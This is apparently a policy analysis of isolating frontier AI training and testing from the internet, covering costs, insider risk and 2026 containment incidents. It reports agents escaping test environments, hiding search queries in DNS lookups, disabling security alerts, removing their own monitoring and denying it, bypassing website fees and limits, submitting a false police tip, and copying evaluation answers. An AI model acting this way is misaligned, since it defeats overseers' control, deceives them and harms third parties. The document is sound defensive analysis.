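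Ji suggests a less permanent arrangement, telling Gold that more aggressive isolation of test models "might require flying engineers out to a data center" to plug into the network there, instead of running tests in the cloud. This would suit a short test of dangerous abilities, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. A few engineers could prepare the software packages in advance, travel to a disconnected machine and leave after the test. Such visits don't suit training, which lasts for months, and OpenAI's agents also reached the internet during training runs.

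There is little published evidence on how much slower people work in classified facilities, and none of it seems to concern AI researchers. Some of the lost time is easy to estimate. If storing a phone and passing through the vestibule takes five minutes, and someone does it four times a day, they lose 20 minutes, or about 4 percent of an eight-hour day.

The loss of outside tools probably matters more. An engineer inside cannot look up an error message on the live web, and every outside programming assistant would need a separate copy, licence and computers inside the boundary. AI developers are better placed than most employers because they can run their own coding models inside. They could also open a shielded office early and find out what slows people down while mistakes are still easy to fix.

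OpenAI's staff already work under some restrictions of this kind. Wilkins, citing the Financial Times, describes fingerprint scanners in the company's offices, limits on who may see or discuss sensitive work, and computers that need approval for outside connections. He treats these measures as a response to spying and poaching. They are much milder than an air gap, because approved connections still work and employees can keep their phones.

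### Insiders

An air gap makes insiders more important because a spy who can't get in over the network needs an employee, a contractor or a supplier to carry a drive, plant a device or approve a harmful file. That person may help willingly or because a foreign state has threatened their family. Other insiders may just be careless, and a disconnected network can encourage carelessness if staff assume that nothing can go wrong inside it.

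The two-person rule protects well against one dishonest employee but less well against two. Suppose a site has 200 custodians, two of whom work for a foreign state, and randomly forms 50 pairs each day. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so the two spies would work together about once every 400 days, and a patient state could wait that long.

If staff choose their own partners, any spies among them can work together every day. Rotating the pairs, which NIST recommends considering, is therefore very important. Adding a third person for the most sensitive operations would also help, but it would require more staff.

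NIST also warns against requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. A sensible rule for an AI cluster would let one person stop a run but require two to restart it. A saboteur could abuse the power to stop runs, but losing a day of training does less harm than leaving an agent loose on the network.

Monitoring can catch what initial vetting misses. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, refers to "compelling evidence" that signs such as continuing discontent and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. Personnel records can therefore help investigators, though NIST notes that using them raises privacy concerns. Close surveillance could also turn some loyal staff against their employer.

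Employees who leave take what they know with them. The SL5 Standard's post-employment restrictions would conflict with California law, which makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. A developer there can still enforce confidentiality, but it would struggle to prove that a former custodian had described a training method to a new employer.

Thiergart and colleagues call a misbehaving AI model a "distinct form of insider threat". Two cases from early October 2026 resemble what a human insider might do. Clubic reports that one OpenAI agent, working on an internal programming task, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

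Neither agent needed the internet to do this, so an air gap would not have prevented it. A two-person rule for changes to the monitoring system might have, if both approvers were people and read the change before approving it.

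## AI systems already trained or run in isolation

Several AI systems already operate without the internet. Most run finished models that a company trained on connected clusters. A finished model is much easier to isolate than one in development, because its weights stay fixed, its software changes slowly and staff need to bring in far less.

### A language model for US intelligence agencies

In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network with no connection to the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. That claim holds only for large commercial models, since anyone could already run a small open model on an offline laptop.

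About 10,000 people could in theory use the service through a network open only to the US government. The air gap therefore surrounded a network with many users, as in the SL5 design.

Microsoft kept the model static, so it could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. A secret in one analyst's question therefore could not turn up later in an answer to somebody else. This also meant that no training data had to cross the boundary. Little is public about how new documents, patches or model versions got in.

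The agencies gave up live web search and had to accept an older model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before the service went live, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. OpenAI released the newer GPT-4o the week after the announcement.

### National laboratories and disconnected clouds

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network later that year. Scientists with security clearances at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories can use the model for classified work, but researchers without clearances can no longer use the machine.

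To install its model at a weapons laboratory, OpenAI had to let a copy of the weights leave the company. The laboratory probably guards them at least as well as OpenAI does, but every such installation creates another copy that a spy could try to steal.

Google sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, a set of servers that a customer can run and manage without any link to Google or the internet. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025, and the US government has authorised the product for Secret and Top Secret work. Microsoft's main service for OpenAI models also received approval for Top Secret data in 2025.

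These arrangements also limit the developer, which cannot monitor for misuse or withdraw a faulty model remotely because it cannot reach the network. OpenAI tried to keep some control when it agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the US military's classified networks. It said the models would run in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards and that cleared OpenAI staff would be involved.

### OpenAI's offline world

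OpenAI's offline training isolates models still in development. It followed the company's tightening of security in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had also stopped code execution in its research clusters, and later restored a narrower path for it, assessing individual workloads before letting them resume. Engineers removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights.

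The strictest rules applied to Astra, the model line that OpenAI was then preparing. Some Astra training met these rules, but many other Astra workloads had to wait until staff could move them to upgraded environments. Staff gave priority to safety research.

By September, OpenAI was already training its frontier models in the offline environment of saved pages that it described publicly on 23 October. Campbell reports that agents there still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

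OpenAI offers its business customers a similar store of saved pages, and the service's limits suggest what a model in training may be missing. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that ChatGPT can read a page only if the store contains it. The company advises against using the service for work that needs up-to-the-minute information, guaranteed access to a particular address or "audit-grade evidence". A model that trains on saved pages can learn to search and compare sources, but it gets less practice with changing prices or moved pages, except on simulated sites.

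One advantage of training with saved web pages is that every attempt at a task can use the same pages, so differences in score come from the model and not from changes on the web.

Another disadvantage is that a capable model might notice that it is working in a copy, for instance because no page is newer than the last import. It could then behave well only for as long as it thinks it is in a test. In September, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models realise they are being tested, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

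### The September escape and the pause

A DNS misconfiguration on 20 September 2026 gave a model in an offline environment access to the internet during a training run. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes the access as limited. OpenAI had removed the internet from the model's tools, but the cluster was still physically connected to it, so one wrong setting was enough to give the model access.

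OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. On 20 September the alert came quickly, but the model apparently kept working for almost two and a half hours. Help Net Security reports that under a rule the company set in August for likely breaches of critical security boundaries, teams were expected to pause the affected activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

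On 28 September, during the pause in frontier training that followed, OpenAI published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described a full safety case as an "aspirational north star".

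Some of the guidelines apply directly to isolation. One, as The Indian Express describes it, is a priority alert that calls the person on duty and automatically pauses the run. Such an alert would probably have stopped the model within minutes on 20 September. Another is to keep transcripts of agents' work in write-once storage, so that an agent cannot alter them.

Under the guidelines, developers should also attack every service that a model can access during training, such as the internet cache, which stores saved pages. This is sensible because the cache, like the package service through which agents escaped in July, is a program that answers requests from thousands of agents. An agent that took over the cache could leave messages for other agents or change the pages they read.

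### Testing by OpenAI's own agents

Before resuming frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, OpenAI gave its attacking agents a large amount of computing power and had them look for weaknesses elsewhere as well as in the network boundary. The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, and they found a hardware channel through which separate agents could communicate. OpenAI says it has addressed both.

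Testing of this kind is good at finding flaws but much weaker at showing that none remain. The next model may be better at hacking than the ones that did the testing, and a misaligned tester could leave a flaw out of its report. OpenAI addresses the first problem by repeating the tests. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company said it had reserved "substantial compute" for continuous testing and had made the results part of the safety cases for frontier training. In its September guidelines, it suggests using checkpoints from current training runs as attackers, after a safety analysis, so that the attackers are about as capable as the models they are meant to help contain.

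OpenAI has not set a date for restoring internet access. It plans to keep the restriction until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Campbell notes that it did not specify the improvements.

The policy was still in force on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. The isolation applies only to the research stage. A model that passes a safety review moves to internal use and may later go to customers, with more access at each step. OpenAI therefore has to rely largely on a model's behaviour in the offline world to decide whether to trust it on the real internet. The company also monitors models after they leave research, and this now covers every internal deployment that uses tools.

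### Why this is not an air gap

OpenAI has published nothing showing that its training clusters are physically disconnected. In November the company described "network and cloud perimeters" that cut a cluster off from the internet. Such perimeters normally consist of network equipment and cloud settings, which people can misconfigure. OpenAI also wrote that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from getting "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. That aim permits authorised connections, and the company's clusters have kept some for staff and supporting services.

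The table compares the arrangement with Microsoft's 2024 service.

| | Microsoft's service for intelligence agencies | OpenAI's offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Answering questions with a finished model | Training and testing new models |
| Cut off from | The internet | The live internet, as far as the models are concerned |
| How data and updates enter | Not public | Staff add saved pages and software; managed connections remain |
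| Who has access | About 10,000 government users, in theory | OpenAI's researchers, who can work remotely |
| What users give up | Live search and the newest models | Practice on live websites, and time lost to pauses |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described training a frontier model behind a full air gap. The models in the classified deployments above were trained elsewhere and then brought in. A government could be training a frontier model in secret, but it would need a very large cluster and many of the few people who know how to do it.

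Cluster size alone would not prevent a developer from training a frontier model in isolation. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs nuclear weapons simulations on a classified network and has more than 44,000 accelerators. That is well over twice as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 run in 2024, though today's largest AI clusters are bigger. Weapons simulation is easier to isolate than frontier training because its programs change slowly, its data comes mostly from the laboratories themselves, and its users already have clearances. A frontier developer would have to bring in far more data and software, and would also have to vet its researchers first.

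### Anthropic's restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic extended its existing block on live internet access to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company had found that Claude models were taking unintended actions on real websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the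 cases much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

One of the form submissions shows why a practice copy is a poor safeguard while the model can still access the live site. An unreleased research model had a copy of a government form to practise on. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model filled in and submitted the real form. Without a live connection, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

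On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

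Anthropic will restrict internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It has dropped some public evaluations, which let outsiders compare Claude with other companies' models, and moved others offline. Anthropic has also added tools that detect and block unsafe requests, and says that they stopped all the reported cases when it tested them. This result is weak evidence that the tools would stop new cases, because the company already knew what they had to catch.

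The cut-off of live access during evaluations does not cover everything Claude does inside Anthropic. In one case that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while a researcher was using it for ordinary internal work, so the cut-off would not have stopped it. Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts from internal use and training environments. It is also removing or fixing training tasks that reward a model for getting around the limits of its tools, which would make the model less likely to learn this behaviour.

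### When a test needs the internet

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three break-ins, disclosed by the company in July, in which Claude models reached the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. It also describes a separate test that summer in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

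A physical air gap would have prevented the July break-ins, as long as the test environment itself was inside it. It would also have prevented the harm in AISI's test, but only by changing what the test measured. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A hacker can look up documentation or download a tool during an attack, so a model tested without those resources may look less dangerous than it is.

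AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to restrict internet access more closely, monitor tests in real time and reconsider their design. It made these changes with support from Britain's NCSC and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. The riskiest tests stopped for several weeks while developers were preparing new models.

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, also focuses on control. It covers tests in which agents can run code or access credentials or networks, and tests in which developers have switched off a model's safeguards. It advises organisations to give agents as few permissions as possible, use credentials that expire quickly, rehearse emergency shutdowns and ensure that operators can isolate a system when needed.

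## What isolation costs and why developers refuse or accept it

Developers have published very little about what it costs to isolate a frontier cluster, but a worked example can show which costs matter most. At $4 million each, the price in MIRI's shielding study, 1,000 racks cost $4 billion. If the developer writes them off evenly over four years, the racks lose about $2.7 million of value every day, even when idle.

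MIRI's design puts a metal box around every eight racks, so this cluster would need 125 boxes. At $35,000 to $150,000 per box, the parts would cost $4.4 million to $18.8 million, about as much as leaving the cluster idle for two to seven days. The price of the parts is therefore unlikely to deter developers.

### A cost account for 1,000 racks

The figures below are rough guesses meant to show proportions. They assume an ordinary employee costs $250,000 a year and works 1,760 hours, so keeping one post filled day and night takes five people and costs $1.25 million a year.

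| Cost | Assumptions | Per year | In idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | From MIRI's lowest estimate to ten times its highest, spread over four years | $1–47 million | 0.4–17 |
| Transfers | A transfer station with two people always on duty; screening of saved web pages | $9–30 million | 3–11 |
| Extra staff on site | 20 more posts, filled day and night | $25 million | 9 |
| Idle hardware | 1 percent of chips waiting for repair; one week's stoppage a year | $29 million | 11 |
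| Slower research | 1,000 researchers and the cluster get 5 to 25 percent less done | $100–500 million | 37–183 |

The upper construction figure, $188 million before it is spread over four years, allows for a certified room, for which there seems to be no public price. Underground bunkers provide a rough comparison. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes a bunker company's owner, who says bunkers cost over $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. At the same floor space per rack as the SKA telescope's computer building, 1,000 racks need about 115,000 square feet, so a bunker would add about $115 million. Because a bunker is designed to keep out bombs and may still leak radio waves, this comparison shows only that $188 million is a plausible order of magnitude.

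A late opening could cost more than the shield. If delivered racks sit idle for 90 days while welders and testers finish their work, the developer loses about $246 million.

The account's transfer costs are based on a one-petabyte store of saved pages, of which one percent changes each day, resulting in 3.65 petabytes of imports a year. Having a language model read all the text would cost about $23 million at RAND's 2024 price ceiling, or $2.3 million with a model that costs a tenth as much. If the model flags one page in a thousand and a person spends a minute on each flagged page, the site needs another 17 reviewers, at a little over $4 million.

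The 20 extra posts cover guards, escorts, security staff, engineers on shift and the second technician at each repair. The week of downtime is for shield tests and patches that need a restart.

Slower research is the largest cost of isolation and the hardest to estimate. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, a one percent slowdown wastes $10 million in pay and another $10 million in cluster time. The other four costs total $64 million to $131 million a year, so a slowdown of three to seven percent would match them. A developer that expects a two percent slowdown will decide very differently from one that expects 20 percent.

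Several assumptions could change the result. Writing the racks off over six years lowers the cost of an idle day to $1.8 million, while including the building, cooling and network would raise it. If researchers queue enough work to keep the machines busy, the developer loses mainly the researchers' pay, which halves the largest cost. The slowdown should also shrink as AI agents take over more of the experiments. But the estimate leaves out lost sales, which would add $500 million for each month of delay if the model would earn that much a month.

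### What incomplete isolation has cost

A developer that keeps its cluster connected also loses money when containment fails. OpenAI's pause after the escape of 20 September lasted 11 days, according to Clubic, and the company decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. For the example cluster, 11 idle days would cost $30 million, and abandoning a run that had used all the racks for a month would waste another $82 million. The two-week pause in August would add $38 million. The pause figures are upper limits, because a developer can give the chips other work.

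OpenAI said in August that its stricter environments had brought great cost and delay. Those environments were still far from air-gapped, and the company still has to test the connections it kept. Each percent of the example cluster set aside for that testing would cost $10 million a year.

Weak isolation also harms outsiders. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI's agents compromised four services in July. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne says he suspects there are victims nobody knows about.

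Isolation slows a developer's own research, while much of the benefit goes to other companies that would otherwise have been hacked. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore isolate too little. Lawsuits, insurance premiums or a legal duty could make the developer bear some of the cost of those hacks.

### Why developers refuse

Competition makes slower research more harmful to a developer than the account suggests. A five percent slowdown sets a developer back about 18 days a year, which its rivals may use to get ahead. For this reason, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. His doubt is weaker if every leading developer has to accept the same restriction, since the slowdown would then not change who is ahead. No such rule is in sight in the United States, where the administration opposes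 binding regulation that could hinder innovation amid competition with China, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

But theft can also erase a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival that would catch up at once by stealing the weights, and an air gap would prevent the theft. If the air gap slows the developer by five percent, it preserves more of the lead on average when the chance of theft is more than about 10 percent a year. With a 25 percent slowdown, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. A developer that worries mainly about a domestic competitor, which is unlikely to steal weights, has less reason to accept any slowdown.

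Many developers also rent their computing from cloud providers and therefore only partly control whether it is isolated. The provider manages the machines remotely, spreads its staff over many sites and may own the building, so the developer can't install a shielded steel room or control who enters. Providers do build disconnected clouds for governments, which suggests that developers could pay and contract for isolation. A developer with clusters at several sites would need such an arrangement at each one, plus a safe way to connect them.

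The most direct obstacle to isolation is that developers earn revenue from customers, who have to reach the models over the internet. A developer with a single pool of chips can use them for customers during the day and for training at night, but it loses this flexibility if some of the chips are behind an air gap. If the split forces it to own five percent more chips, its costs rise by $50 million a year for a fleet the size of the example cluster.

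Some of the people who secure these clusters resist air gaps. The published summary of *So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (Edher, 2026), a conference talk by Anthropic security engineer Ziyad Edher, describes a true air gap as impractical for remote research. Anthropic instead relies on a speed cap, which works because the weights are several terabytes while legitimate traffic is only a few megabytes per second. Like any speed cap, this protects the weights but does little to stop agents.

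An air gap can also weaken over time. According to the abstract of a talk at the SoCal Linux Expo (2026), software updates, data transfers and monitoring each restore a little connectivity, until a network still called air-gapped has several ways in. A developer could then have slower research without the protection. This is a reason to budget for inspections, and it counts more against a poorly maintained air gap than a well-run one.

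One sceptic who has done formal security work, writing in an online discussion of RAND's levels, thinks companies will never adopt the measures that SL5 needs. He agrees that such measures are necessary but thinks the isolation requirement alone is enough to prevent their adoption. In his experience, organisations ask for high security, refuse to do what it takes, and usually put in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. He also doubts that even the full set of measures would protect a file in daily use from a state's top-priority effort for two years.

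Events in 2026 support part of his prediction. OpenAI gave up live internet access during frontier training, which many outsiders would have thought unlikely a year earlier. But it did so only after a serious incident, and it kept connections for its staff and services, as it has openly said. The intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that run language models on isolated networks are a counterexample to "never", but they already had secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't sell their models' answers to the public.

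### Why others want it anyway

On 13 October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio announced an open letter on X, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed it. NDTV reported more than 200 signatories at first, dpa-AFX 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom 499 by 19 October.

The signatories ask organisations that develop, deploy or test models with cyber capabilities to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately and "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models". They also ask governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models outside access. They want organisations to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

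The word "initially" shows that the signatories treat an air gap as a stopgap until better methods exist. InfoCom reports that, for models that stay connected, they want developers to weigh how much a model is allowed to do against how unpredictable its behaviour is. A temporary restriction with common standards would burden each company less than a permanent one it adopts alone, which answers part of Adler's objection. But the signatories don't say how long "initially" might last, and alignment research could take many years.

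The request also covers deployment, which many accounts leave out. NDTV, for example, describes the models as cut off "during testing". AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released. Read literally, the requested default would have required OpenAI to take that product offline. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test, and the signatories may have meant only models without guardrails, but their wording doesn't say so.

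The computer scientist Yann LeCun did not sign. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, in The News International, reports that he attributes the incidents to engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His diagnosis is compatible with the first request, because the signatories blame poor security practice as well as the models' behaviour, and a physical gap protects particularly well against engineering mistakes such as a wrong setting. The same article quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who considers the existing EU AI Act sufficient. She objects to new rules more than to the air gap.

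Security companies had called for true air gaps in testing soon after the July attack. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity work, told Alspach, "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." He reasoned that an agent will look for weaknesses in each layer around it to reach the next. Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider air gaps. A third company in the article, World Wide Technology, offered its own test centre for such testing. All three sell security services and would gain if developers agreed, but Sidhu's reasoning matches what happened in July.

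The SL5 Task Force bases its case on timing, since nobody can add the necessary buildings and hardware shortly before its target of 2028 or 2029. Jones reports that an ordinary data centre takes one and a half to three years to build. One started at the end of 2026 would therefore open between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose shielding the example cluster costs S during construction, and adding it later costs the same plus the 90 idle days worth $246 million. If p is the chance that the developer will need the shield, building it now pays when

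S < p × (S + $246 million)

That requires a chance of about 7 percent at MIRI's upper estimate of $19 million, and 43 percent at ten times that price. A developer can therefore easily justify cheap preparations even if it doubts it will ever need them, but it needs a firmer belief in the threat to justify a certified room. The formula also leaves out anything that cannot be added later at any price, and including it would favour building early. The Task Force's point applies only to things that take years to arrange. A developer can build the room now and keep its network connections until it decides to cut them.

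### Which work is worth isolating

Most of these arguments are too broad when people apply them to a whole company, because the danger and the cost depend on what the machines are doing.

| Work | Main danger that isolation reduces | Cost of a full air gap | Is it worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous evaluations | Agents attack outsiders | Low: a few racks for a few weeks | Usually |
| Reinforcement learning | Agents attack outsiders; theft | High: researchers change the tasks constantly | Depends on the slowdown |
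| Pre-training | Theft of checkpoints | Moderate: fixed data and fewer people | If later stages are isolated too |
| Internal use | Agents attack outsiders; theft | Very high for office work, lower for automated research | Mainly for automated research |
| Public service | Theft | Loss of the service | No |

Dangerous evaluations are the easiest work to isolate. Ten racks used for two weeks lose about $380,000 in value. If preparing the software takes another two weeks, the hardware cost doubles to about $770,000, and travel and guards might bring the total to $1 million. That is a small fraction of the $30 million that an 11-day pause would cost the example cluster. Preparation is also manageable because staff know the tasks in advance. ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, consists of 898 real software flaws that agents try to turn into working attacks, according to InfoCom.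 Staff can list the packages each flaw requires and carry them in.

The main objection to isolation is that a sealed test may be unrealistic. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, told Insurance Journal that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", which for some models may include controlled internet access. Irregular's misconfigurations had let models reach the internet during some evaluations, but his point is still fair, and AISI gave its agents internet access for the same reason.

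However, a sealed test can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. If the model breaks into well-defended targets without the internet, the developer doesn't need to repeat the test online. If it fails, a connected test is still useful because the model might succeed with outside help. Developers could run the sealed test first, which would keep the most capable models off the internet for as long as possible. Testers can also build a private copy of part of the internet inside the air gap, with its own search pages, documentation and targets.

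Live internet access can also make a test a less accurate measure of a model's skill, because the model can look up the answers. InfoCom reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the limits of its test environment and copied evaluation answers from GitHub.

Whether to air-gap reinforcement learning is harder to judge. OpenAI already runs it without access to the live internet. A full air gap would close the remaining connections to outside networks, but everyone who builds or changes training tasks would then have to follow the isolated site's rules. The resulting slowdown in their work is the largest drawback considered here.

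A developer can compromise by isolating only the riskiest training. If hacking tasks use 100 of the 1,000 racks and occupy 100 of the 1,000 researchers, even a 25 percent slowdown there costs $50 million a year, a tenth of what it would cost across the whole cluster. The developer then has to move the model between the isolated racks and the rest. This is practical if hacking tasks form a separate stage of training, with one transfer in and one out, but awkward if they are mixed with other tasks throughout the run.

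Pre-training is the easiest stage to isolate. But if the pre-trained checkpoint then moves to a connected cluster for reinforcement learning, a thief can wait and steal it there. The air gap would have protected the weights for only a few months, while the model was unfinished. A developer that fears theft therefore gains much more by isolating the later stages too.

Whether isolation is practical for internal use depends on the job. Office assistants need outside connections, but an agent that designs experiments and runs them on the same cluster can do most of its work behind the air gap.

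A public service can't run behind an air gap, but customers with secrets of their own may want an isolated copy of a model. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues that air-gapped AI systems are a strategic necessity, citing concerns about data sovereignty, security and privacy. RAND's proposed secure inference centres would serve similar customers, who would be paying partly for the isolation.

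### What partial measures remove

A developer that refuses a full air gap can still adopt parts of one. These parts protect against different dangers, so the choice depends on which danger worries the developer most.

| Measure | Theft of the weights | Sabotage from outside | Agents attacking outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pages in place of the live internet | Little effect | Some protection, because staff can screen the pages | Strong, until an agent finds another route |
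| Cap on outgoing speed | Strong for the weights, none for a key | None | Almost none |
| Radio shielding | Protects keys and short secrets from a nearby receiver | None | Little, since an agent rarely has a receiver outside |
| Two-person approval | Strong against one dishonest insider | Strong against one dishonest insider | Can stop an agent from weakening its own monitoring |
| Automatic pause after an alert | Strong against slow copying | Some, if the sabotage is visible | Shortens an attack but may miss its start |
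| Full air gap | Stops theft over the network; people can still carry weights out | Limited, because data and software still come in | Strong |

The speed cap is probably the best value against theft, because it needs little equipment and leaves most researchers' work unchanged. Saved pages are the best value for containing agents, provided that someone keeps checking the other connections. Clubic reports that in the September escape, direct requests to search engines were blocked, but the model hid its questions in the domain names it looked up.

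Shielding is the least useful of these measures on its own. It becomes worthwhile only after the operator has closed the network routes and restricted phones and drives.

The main advantage of automatic pauses is speed. OpenAI said after July that it aimed to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal. In that time, an agent sending one request per second makes 1,800 requests, which may be enough to break into a poorly protected server. A program that stops the run itself can act within seconds, but it also reacts to false alarms. Stopping all 1,000 racks for an hour costs about $114,000, so ten false alarms a week would cost $59 million a year. If each alarm stops only a run using five percent of the racks, the cost falls to about $3 million. Developers can therefore afford very sensitive alarms if they divide the cluster so that stopping one suspicious run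 doesn't interrupt the others.
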